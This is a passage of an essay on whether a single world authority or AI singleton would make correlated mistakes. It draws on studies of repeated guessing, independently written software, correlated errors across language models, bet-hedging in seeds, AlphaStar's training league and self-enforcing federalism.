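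As AI improves, the greater danger may shift from a single decision-maker to many independent ones. As long as misaligned systems can do only limited damage, a solution found in one place has time to spread. Once a system can design weapons that could destroy civilisation, the least careful project matters most. Critics also doubt that companies would share a solution, because they would have to give up valuable commercial secrets. Regulators could require every project to meet the same safety standard, but the two sides disagree about whether rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation.

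Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved so fast that the first AGI project became far more powerful than everyone else. That project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. The note argues that this possibility is a reason to prefer a project run by a coalition of democratic countries over one run by a company or a single government. If one country in the coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

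The coalition would govern under a temporary agreement and commit to renegotiating it after a fixed number of years. Countries would have fixed shares of the vote, so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought presents these as tentative conclusions about one scenario and doesn't claim they are right all things considered.

Countries left outside the project would need large benefits from it and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal its technology, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it. Trying to reduce the number of dangerous decision-makers could therefore increase the danger in the meantime.

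## How independent attempts from one source turn out to be

If a singleton ran many different experiments within its own domain, they might still fail together because they came from one source. Nobody has measured this for a world government, but psychologists and computer scientists have measured it on a smaller scale in one person's repeated guesses, programs that separate teams wrote from the same instructions, and answers from many copies of one AI model.

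### One person guessing many times

In the last weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the Dutch casino chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent container. The people who came closest each year shared €100,000. Many players guessed more than once, which let van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) compare asking one person repeatedly with asking several people once. Their paper, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, uses nearly 1.2 million guesses and measures errors on a logarithmic scale, because people who guess large numbers tend to be off by some multiplicative factor.

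They split the error of each guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

The shared bias, μ, is the same for everyone, as when a container's shape makes it look fuller than it is. The personal bias, u, differs between people but stays the same each time one person guesses, and its variance is τ². The noise, v, changes with every guess and has variance σ². Averaging many guesses by one person removes only the noise, while averaging across people reduces the personal bias too:

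expected squared error of t guesses by one person = μ² + τ² + σ²/t

expected squared error of one guess by each of T people = μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

If one person could guess endlessly, σ²/t would shrink to zero. The two errors would then be equal when:

T = 1 + σ²/τ²

After allowing for learning, van Dolder and van den Assem found that τ² was about twice σ². Averaging infinitely many guesses by one person would therefore be about as good as averaging single guesses from 1.5 people. The effective-number formula gives the same limit, since two guesses by one person have a correlation of about two-thirds, excluding the bias that everyone shares.

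Averaging two guesses that a player made at the same moment reduced the squared error by 16 to 18 percent, while averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30 percent. With the longer delay, the correlation between the guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5, perhaps because people forgot how they had reached the first one. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. An earlier replication study had also found no benefit from delay. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that, even with unlimited waiting, one person's guesses would be worth no more than two people's.

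Asking more people doesn't remove the shared bias either. In 2015 more than 160,000 people took part, and their typical guess was 86 percent too high. In the two previous years, the typical guess was 19 and 32 percent too low.

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to get a second opinion from within. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was told to play one. Sincere dissent stimulated better thinking than any of the three kinds of role-playing they tried. People may take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker doesn't believe it. A singleton that wanted useful criticism would probably do better to protect officials who already disagreed with it than to assign loyal ones to criticise it.

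### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams of software engineers separately write a program to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. Engineers have used variants of this method in Airbus flight controls and railway signalling. If three programs each failed on one input in a thousand and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

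*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching a missile interceptor. They worked without consulting one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the trial began.

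In the million tests that followed, the programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. That was 100.5 standard deviations above the number expected if the programs failed independently, which implies an expected number of about 126.

Critics objected that professionals might have done better than students. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that later experiments also found shared mistakes, though better quality control made them rarer. By Bishop's count, even the most widespread fault appeared in only four of the students' 27 programs.

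### Why separate teams fail together

Also in 1985, D. E. Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a theory of why independence fails. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two teams that work separately will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

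The first term is the rate at which programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever inputs differ in difficulty, so separately written programs fail together more often than that, even if the programmers never meet and share no training.

Suppose that 99 percent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while on each of the remaining 1 percent, one program in ten fails. Each program then fails on average on one input in a thousand. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Governments may follow the same pattern if they all manage routine business well but struggle with banking crises.

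Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure under methods A and B, then:

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. In the example, suppose method B also fails one time in ten on 1 percent of inputs, but on a different 1 percent. A program written with method A and one written with method B would then never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Two teams that both used method A would still fail together on one input in ten thousand, even if they worked in complete isolation.

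Negative correlation occurs in practice, at least between individual faults. Bishop describes a project in which English, Norwegian and Finnish teams wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. Researchers later took pairs of faults from early versions of the programs and switched them on and off. In some pairs, the two faults never caused failures at the same time, because one always produced a false "1" and the other a false "0". Similarly, a drug regulator that errs only by rejecting good drugs would never be wrong about the same drug as one that errs only by approving bad ones.

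The task itself can also make failures coincide. Suppose each program must raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition has no effect while another is true, because the alarm sounds anyway. When all the other conditions are false, the mistakes in every program show up at once, even if the programmers made them independently. Bishop points out that the missile program contains many steps like this, so it may be close to a worst case. A long economic boom can similarly hide bad lending in many countries until a recession exposes it in all of them.

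A shared specification can also cause shared errors, and a central coordinator can help prevent them. In one experiment with flight-control software, a coordinator sent a correction to every team whenever one found a problem in the specification. No faults from the specification remained after testing, and an average group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program. In an earlier NASA experiment, where misreadings of the specification were common, the improvement was only about fourfold.

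But this process finds only gaps, ambiguities and contradictions. If the specification is clear but wrong, every team will build the wrong thing. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on varied software may lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification" and suggests introducing variety at a higher level, for example by protecting a reactor with physically different systems. For a government, that would mean trying different goals as well as different ways of reaching one goal.

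### AI systems repeat the experiment

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made such experiments cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same 200-test screening.

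More than half of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests. But on 429 tests, two or more failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

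Ron and his co-authors then formed every group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173.

Two-thirds of the groups had no failures, and voting reliably overruled the very bad program. But the groups that did fail failed about 416 tests on average, nearly all of them because of the shared mistakes, since a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs make.

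In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks. They gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of instruction. They then compared how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have if the programs had failed independently.

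Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain independent failures would have brought. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. No combination of models did better than the best single model, which was right 98 percent of the time. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed.

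Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it. Someone who compared only the symptoms would have thought these failures far more independent than they were. A government could make the same mistake by treating unemployment in one province and shortages in another as unrelated when both came from the same price controls.

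### Making copies differ

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were worth hardly more. The market of ten was right 68 percent of the time, about the same as a single copy.

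The copies could see the current betting odds, but that access can't explain most of the correlation, which was still about 0.6 when copies answered separately. Across different families of models, the correlation was about 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and co-authors compared three ways of making forecasters differ. The first gave copies of a model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. The second varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The third mixed models from different families.

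| Remedy | Correlation before | Correlation after | Independent forecasters (out of ten) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different roles | 0.60 | 0.44 | 2.05 | 70% → 73% |
| Different temperatures | 0.60 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 70% → 66% |
| Different model families | 0.68 | 0.40 | 2.2 | not comparable |

Mixing model families gave the lowest correlation, but giving a single model different roles did almost as well. The rise in accuracy with roles could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. Even with the best remedy, ten forecasters were worth little more than two independent ones.

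The temperature results show why low correlation is not a goal in itself. At a very high temperature, the correlation between copies fell to 0.21, making ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters, but each copy's accuracy also fell, from about 70 percent to 62 percent. Randomness makes errors more independent partly by adding new ones. If every member of a committee decided by tossing a coin, their errors would be fully independent, but the committee would do no better than chance.

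The success of roles seems to conflict with Nemeth's finding about devil's advocates, and with the programming study, where asking for unconventional solutions made little difference. One possible reason is that "skeptic" suggests a particular way of examining a question, while "unconventional" doesn't. The tasks were also very different, so it is unclear how much useful variety instructions alone can create.

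Much of the similarity between copies came from a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rated higher. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after this stage. In one family, the stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. In a larger model of that family, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but also accuracy from 68 to 78 percent.

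A singleton that trained all its officials to meet one standard could face a similar trade-off. The officials might be more competent, but their remaining mistakes might be more alike.

Choosing models for their differences can also help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models structure their writing by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers together. Texts that share more patterns shrink more. Groups of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. Differences in the answers' meaning predicted no such improvement once Tieman and Markou accounted for differences in structure.

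### Different developers, similar mistakes

Having several sources doesn't guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models from many developers. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

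Models from the same developer agreed more often than others, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. If that pattern is general, competition could make AI systems more alike as they improve. But in the programming study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the difference between these results, since accurate models that all gave the right answer to a question the key had wrong would all be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also much more plausible than others, so models can easily agree more often than they would by choosing at random.

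The same pattern appears when models estimate quantities from rough assumptions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates, and one answer from each of thirty models is equivalent to 1.65.

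These similarities could affect separate states as well as a singleton. If two hundred governments all took advice from the same few AI models, they would have a new common cause of error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for early signs of this among forecasters on Metaculus. After the release of ChatGPT, their forecasts moved towards what language models would have suggested, but mostly because both moved towards the truth. The study found no clear sign of further influence, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and less expert users might defer to the models more.

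### Hard questions or a shared source?

The size of these correlations depends partly on how researchers measure them. Spiro reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Since any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, they tend to move together even if the forecasts are unrelated.

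Suppose two people independently forecast a series of fair coin tosses by naming random probabilities around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. By this measure, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though they shared no information. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the three models reach their answers in similar ways.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise the more general problem that models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard. Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam, and an analyst who expects this won't treat their shared mistakes as a sign that they had the same teacher. When Jo and co-authors reanalysed the data from the study of 350 models, estimating how hard each question was, most of the apparent similarity on one of the question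 sets disappeared, and some pairs of models had slightly negative correlations.

But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real common cause of errors. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, because the method classified questions that all of them missed as hard. When they added models from other developers, some of which could answer those questions, they found that OpenAI's models did share mistakes.

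A singleton's analysts would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. If every province failed at something, they might conclude that the problem was too hard for anyone, because there would be no independent society that had solved it.

Voters can err together because a question is hard for everyone or because they learned the same falsehood. The majority is wrong in both cases, but the cause matters when choosing between one authority and many. Separate states would also fail at problems that are hard for everyone, so only the additional correlation from sharing a source counts against a singleton.

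The most useful evidence therefore compares one source with several on the same questions. In the betting experiment, the correlation was 0.68 within a family of models and 0.40 between families. For rough estimates, it was 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models. Changing the source lowered the correlation in both cases, but more than half of it remained. Some of the remainder must come from hard questions and some from developers training their models on similar text. Independent societies might differ more than AI models do, or less if Hanson is right about a common elite culture.

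### When results show which attempt worked

In most of these studies, the group had to combine its answers without knowing which were right. A government that tries ten policies can often see which ones work, and this makes correlated attempts much more useful.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so someone who could try each answer and see which one worked would almost always have found the right one, despite the highly correlated errors.

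As in the job-training example, correlation does much less harm when people can pick the best attempt than when they must average them all. Relying on the AI studies would therefore make us too pessimistic about experiments with quick, clear results, such as trials of different tax-payment reminders.

The results from the AI programs are a better guide to policies whose harm is rare or slow to appear. The programs that failed on about 419 inputs in a million had all passed 200 random tests, because a program with that failure rate had only about an 8 percent chance of failing any of them. A pilot scheme that runs for two ordinary years could also miss a weakness that matters only in a financial crisis or a war. A government has to rely on people's judgment to find such weaknesses in advance, so correlated judgments do much more damage here than where a trial can reveal the problem.

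Kim and colleagues had language models mark other models' answers. The judges gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking counts the wrong answer as right. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. If a singleton's evaluators had the same training as the officials who designed its experiments, they might judge failed experiments to be successes for the same reason.

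Some of these studies apply to policy better than others. Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to governments as well as programmers, since it requires only that some problems are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller's result suggests that a singleton might reduce correlated error by assigning its provinces different methods while keeping final authority. The estimate that endless guesses from one person are worth as much as guesses from 1.5 people applies to a dictator who keeps reconsidering a decision, but not to a government that employs millions of people with different personal biases. The figures for AI models apply least well, because they come mostly from small or superseded models on narrow tasks.

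The older software experiments may be the closest parallel to a singleton's provinces, because separate human teams worked for one client and then tested their work. In a German experiment with reactor software, testing caught most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the errors that came from the client's specification. The specification caused 12 of the 104 faults that the researchers found, and 10 of the 18 that remained after testing.

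When researchers returned to the reactor software by the English, Norwegian and Finnish teams, they investigated every disagreement between the three programs instead of letting the majority decide, and exposed 31 of 33 known faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault only if a majority vote revealed it, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, though differences between the programs may explain some of the gap. A singleton could do the same with its provinces. If their results differed unexpectedly, it could look for mistakes in all of them, including the one that seemed to have done best.

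The renewed checks on the reactor software also found a fault shared by the supposedly perfect final versions. The fault came from a mistake in the test the project had used to approve them.

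## How a singleton could run, judge and protect internal experiments

The fault in the reactor software's approval test was hard to find because every finished program had passed that test. A singleton that tried out policies inside its own domain would run a similar risk at three stages: creating policies that really differ, judging which ones succeeded, and letting them run long enough to show results. Creating variety is probably the easiest, since even a single plant can do it.

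### Seeds that wait

Many annual plants produce some seeds that sprout the next season and others that stay dormant in the soil. Dan Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled how this strategy, which biologists call bet-hedging, can help the plant's descendants. If the seeds that sprout meet a bad year, the dormant ones keep the line going.

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A sprouted seed leaves four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed always survives. If a share q of the seeds sprouts each year, their number is multiplied by 1 + 3q in a good year and by 1 − q in a bad one. Over a long period with equal numbers of both:

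growth per year = √[(1 + 3q)(1 − q)]

| Share that sprouts | Good year | Bad year | Average of the two | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| One-third | × 2 | × 0.67 | × 1.33 | × 1.15 |
| One-half | × 2.5 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.12 |
| Two-thirds | × 3 | × 0.33 | × 1.67 | × 1 |
| All | × 4 | × 0 | × 2 | extinction |

Sprouting every seed gives the highest average, but the first bad year kills the whole line, which has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten years. Sprouting one-third gives the fastest long-run growth, about 15 percent a year. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the general formula. If good years have probability p, a sprouted seed yields Y seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives with probability V, then:

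best share to sprout = (pY − V) / (Y − V)

When pY is less than V, it is best for no seeds to sprout. Real plants seem to roughly fit this pattern, since a smaller share of their seeds sprouts where local conditions vary more.

All these seeds follow one inherited rule, so a population can benefit from variety without having several independent sources. The rule only has to make some members do what looks worse on average. It works without a forecast, though with a perfect one the number of seeds would double every year instead of growing by 15 percent.

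Law and Xue also show that a record of the past can help. In their model, bad years come in runs of about five. The seeds do better if their chance of sprouting depends on their age, because those that have waited out a typical bad run are more likely to sprout in a good year. A singleton with good archives could use its own history in the same way.

But seeds in the same field all get the same weather. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, found that faster long-run growth doesn't always make a population more likely to survive, and that survival improves considerably when individuals disperse to places with different histories. A singleton would therefore want its experiments to differ in their circumstances as well as their policies. Even then, a shared threat could end all the experiments, just as a fungus that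 attacked both dormant and sprouted seeds would destroy the whole line.

### A league of game-playing programs

Computer scientists have built variety into a single system. In 2019, the AI company DeepMind trained a program called AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies. A program that learns only by playing against itself can cycle through the same strategies without making progress, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A.

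In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues dealt with this by creating a league of programs with different jobs. Three main agents learned to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier state to encourage new lines of attack. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 distinct players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of human players.

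In a simplified version of the experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A lead of 284 points, the total gain, normally means winning about 84 percent of games. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Internal critics of a government could similarly be useful even if they had no workable programme.

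The league shows that one designer with one goal can create real opposition inside its own system, but AlphaStar had outside help because its programs began by imitating games between people. In the simplified tests, a version that used no human games reached a rating of only 149. A program that has mastered ground units, for example, will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, so random changes almost never lead it to a good air strategy. Human players had already found such strategies. A singleton would inherit a similar stock of ideas from the separate societies that came before it, but nobody outside would add to it.

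Good internal opponents also take a lot of training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to copy the league with less computing power. Giving its exploiters as much training as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per round. With less training, they were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on. A singleton that gave its official critics few resources might get the same result. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at spotting weaknesses, so the original league had probably missed some.

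### Trying a reform in one province

How a singleton organises its administration affects how easily it can experiment. Qian, Roland and Xu (2006), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, compare two arrangements. In the first, each division handles everything for one product or region. For example, a province might run its own schools, buses and teacher training. In the second, each division handles one function everywhere, so a single ministry might run all the world's schools.

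A new kind of school may need different buses and differently trained teachers. A self-contained province can make those adjustments itself. Ministries organised by function save money by specialising, but they have to pass information through the centre, which may misunderstand it. In the model, they gain nothing by changing one function first, because they must fit the new part to the old ones and then refit it when the others change.

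Suppose a government with two self-contained provinces tries a new reform each year. Each province produces 5 units a year. A successful reform permanently adds 5 units a year in each province, while a failed one reduces output by 5 units that year in any province that tries it. Introducing a reform costs 2 units per province, and the government values next year's output at 90 percent of this year's. Under Qian and colleagues' formulas, trying a reform in one province first is better than introducing it everywhere at once if its chance of success is below about 59 percent. If the chance is between about 7 and 13 percent, only the one-province trial is worthwhile, so small trials allow the government to test ideas that would otherwise be too risky.

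The model assumes that a reform that works in one province will work in the other, that the government learns the result within a year, and that nobody has a reason to sabotage or misreport the trial. The first two assumptions are reasonable for a new tax form but not for a new school system.

### What a central planner can do better

Separate states often try the same thing without meaning to. If ten states each picked one of ten designs at random, they would try about 6.5 different designs on average. A planner could cover all ten by assigning a different one to each of ten provinces. If the results were independent, the best design would then beat the average by an expected 1.54 standard deviations instead of about 1.3. The planner could also require every province to publish its failures, and assign provinces different methods so that their failures are less likely to coincide.

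Duplicating a trial can be useful because the second result can show whether the first was luck. A planner could decide which results most need repeating, but it could only test the designs on its list. It might test ten ways of running a state school without considering an education system with no schools.

A singleton made up of advanced AI systems might run internal experiments much better than existing companies or people do. Large companies are often bad at starting new businesses internally, partly because managers protect existing products and partly because the company can't give founders as large a share of the profits as they would get on their own. People explore less than a society does because each has one career and a fairly fixed personality. AI systems that shared the singleton's goals might have no careers to protect, and the singleton could run many long searches at once.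 Better communication could also give the centre much of the local knowledge that past planners lacked.

This argument applies much less to a human world government, whose officials would still have careers to protect. It also assumes that AI systems can share goals without sharing blind spots. Rivals test each other's claims partly because they want those claims to be wrong, and perfectly cooperative searchers would need another reason to doubt each other's claims.

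Random variety is easy to produce. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton that wanted more internal diversity might use evolutionary algorithms, which make many small changes and keep the better results. It is harder to reproduce the work of an entrepreneur who spends ten years on an idea that almost everyone thinks hopeless. Such people get much further from current practice than random changes usually do, because they make many changes that fit together. A singleton would need groups that worked independently for years and then shared what they had learned, without returning to the official view or breaking away altogether.

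### When the judge is wrong

StarCraft has clear winners, but a government must choose how to measure success. Suppose that each policy's score has a correlation of r with its true merit, and that scores and merit both follow bell curves. A policy that scores one standard deviation above average will then, on average, be only r standard deviations above average in merit. This applies to the winner too, so:

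expected gain in merit = r × expected lead of the top score

If r is 0.5, the gain from ten independent trials falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.77, slightly less than the gain from three perfectly judged trials. Running more trials can make up for poor judgment, but at this correlation it would take more than five hundred to match the gain from ten perfectly judged ones.

If worse rules tend to score higher on the measure, running more experiments makes the outcome worse. For the fishing ministry that counted only this year's catch, the correlation between a rule's score and its true merit might be −0.2. If the ministry tried ten rules and adopted the one with the highest score, it would on average do 0.31 standard deviations worse than by choosing at random. With a hundred rules, it would do 0.5 standard deviations worse.

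A judge can also rank every policy correctly but misjudge the value of each one. Suppose three provinces try new teaching methods, and test scores rise by 4, 6 and 9 points. Each method also makes children anxious, a harm equivalent to 7 points that nobody measures. The third method is still the best, but the first two are worse than the old one. Comparing the three provinces can't reveal this, because the same harm is missing from every result.

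Such errors can reinforce themselves. A government's theory affects what it measures, the measurements determine which policies spread, and those policies affect later data. If officials believe that test scores capture everything important about education, they will collect test scores, favour schools that raise them and train the next generation of officials in those schools.

In theory, a perfect reasoner could work out the best experiments by assigning a probability to each hypothesis and updating those probabilities after each result. Even this reasoner would consider only the hypotheses it started with, and it would judge the outcomes by values it took for granted. The calculation would also be far too complex to carry out exactly for problems as large as governing the world.

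### More than one judge

A singleton could reduce this risk by using several evaluators with different standards. Suppose five evaluators' scores each correlate at 0.5 with true merit. If their errors are independent, their average score correlates at 0.79 with merit, and the expected gain from ten trials rises from 0.77 to 1.22 standard deviations. If the evaluators' scores correlate at 0.8 with one another, the gain rises only to 0.84.

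Averaging may still eliminate the most unusual experiments, since most evaluators will dislike them. The singleton could instead let each evaluator keep some experiments going without the others' consent. An unusual idea would then need only one supporter, as Columbus's voyage did.

This rule would protect dangerous experiments as much as promising ones, which is the unilateralist's curse again. A sensible compromise would let one evaluator protect an experiment whose harm stays within its province, such as a pension scheme, but require a majority of at least three for anything whose harm could spread, such as pathogen research.

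The evaluators would also have to disagree about what is worth having. If all five wanted economic growth and differed only in how they forecast it, none would notice if growth were the wrong goal. One might judge provinces by health, another by personal freedom and a third by how well they preserve a religious tradition. The centre would have to tolerate verdicts it thought mistaken, because if it could replace any evaluator whose verdicts it disliked, the five would probably soon share its standard. But evaluators it couldn't replace would begin to look like separate authorities.

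### Keeping unpopular experiments going

A government can cancel a policy that looks wasteful, unlike a plant, which can't recall its dormant seeds after three good years have made them look wasteful. The government may learn the most from the policies it most wants to cancel.

Suppose continuing a trial takes resources worth 10 units, and a success would be worth 60. The trial is worth continuing if its chance of success is above one in six. The centre thinks some unusual trials have only a 10 percent chance, so it ends them. If their true chance is 30 percent, each was worth an expected 18 units, but the centre will never discover its error because it has no results from the trials it ended. The doctors in Zollman's model had the same problem when they all stopped prescribing the better drug.

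The centre could check its judgment by continuing a random sample of the trials it wants to end. If it continued twenty trials that it gave a 10 percent chance of success, it would expect two to succeed. If its ratings were right, six or more would succeed only about 1 percent of the time, so that result would strongly suggest it was too pessimistic. The sample would cost 200 units. On average, the centre would get back 120 if it was right, for a loss of 80, and 360 if the true chance was 30 percent.

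Sticking to the plan is difficult. The centre can easily promise in the first year that a trial will run for ten years. By the fourth year, the results may look bad, the residents may be complaining and the officials who made the promise may have left. Ending the trial will seem reasonable in each case, and sometimes it will be right, because people have to live inside these experiments and it would be cruel to leave them in a failing province just to collect more data.

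The centre's power to cancel policies can also reduce variety even if the centre never uses it. Provincial leaders who expect the centre to end any policy it dislikes will propose policies it already likes. The centre might then mistake its low number of cancellations for evidence that it is very tolerant.

### Ways to bind the centre

The simplest protection is a fixed term. The centre might grant a province a fifteen-year charter, during which it could intervene only if harm spread beyond the province's borders. This would prevent the centre from overreacting to one or two bad years. But fifteen years is too long for a trial of traffic rules and probably too short for one of early schooling. Someone would also have to decide what counts as harm to outsiders, and a centre that considers a policy dangerous will tend to find such harm.

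A protected territory would have more lasting control over its own laws. In 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong's social and economic systems would stay unchanged for fifty years after the 1997 handover. In 2020, China's national legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong, bypassing the territory's own legislature. Britain called this a breach of the agreement, and China denied it. Hong Kong at least had a treaty with another state that could object. A province of a singleton would have only the centre's promise, with no outside state to object if the centre broke it.

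Exit rights give more power to residents. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a system with these rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguishes design devices, in which planners work out the best society and build it, from filter devices, which start with many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. In his "framework for utopia," anyone may start a community, and people leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities are abandoned, while others grow and inspire copies. Nozick argues that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, the framework would be the best way to find it. Because people keep records, they can retry a kind of community they once rejected if conditions change.

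Nozick's framework rules out only communities that force people to join or stay, so a community doesn't have to be liberal internally. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity. It adds that one community might share all its property and another might make a particular form of worship central to public life.

In this system, residents judge communities in place of a central evaluator, so a community that officials consider absurd can last as long as enough people want to live there. But residents can respond only to what they notice. They won't leave because of a harm that will appear in thirty years or that falls mostly on their neighbours, and children usually can't leave. Nozick accepts that moving is hard for people who have put down roots, and suggests that they could sign contracts that compensate them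 if their community changes. Leaving also does little good when every community has the same flaw.

Someone must protect the right to leave, and that protector might abuse its power. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 2005) studies a general version of this problem. If the central government of a federation is too weak, the states will enjoy shared benefits such as defence without paying for them. If it is strong enough to punish them, it may also be strong enough to take over their powers. The paper concludes that a federation lasts only if both the centre and the states have reasons to keep to the bargain.

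In their model, states can restrain the centre by agreeing to punish it together when it oversteps. Suppose twenty provinces each pay the centre 1 unit a year, and the centre would gain 5 units by illegally ending one province's experiment. If only that province withholds its payment for a year, the centre still comes out ahead. If six withhold theirs, it loses more than it gains. Each province will risk withholding payment only if it expects enough others to join in, and a constitution helps by defining which acts they should all respond to.

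This works well against a greedy centre, but less well against one whose mistake the provinces share. If all twenty think an experiment is foolish, they may not want to defend it. They have more reason to defend it if the constitution protects every experiment regardless of merit, because each province may one day need the same protection.

De Figueiredo and Weingast also found that the centre can take more from the states when leaving would hurt them more. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies this reasoning to Russia and suggests that an overly strong centre can take so much that its regions no longer benefit from the federal bargain. A singleton's provinces would be in an even weaker position, because they would have no independent country to join and the centre could stop them from becoming one.

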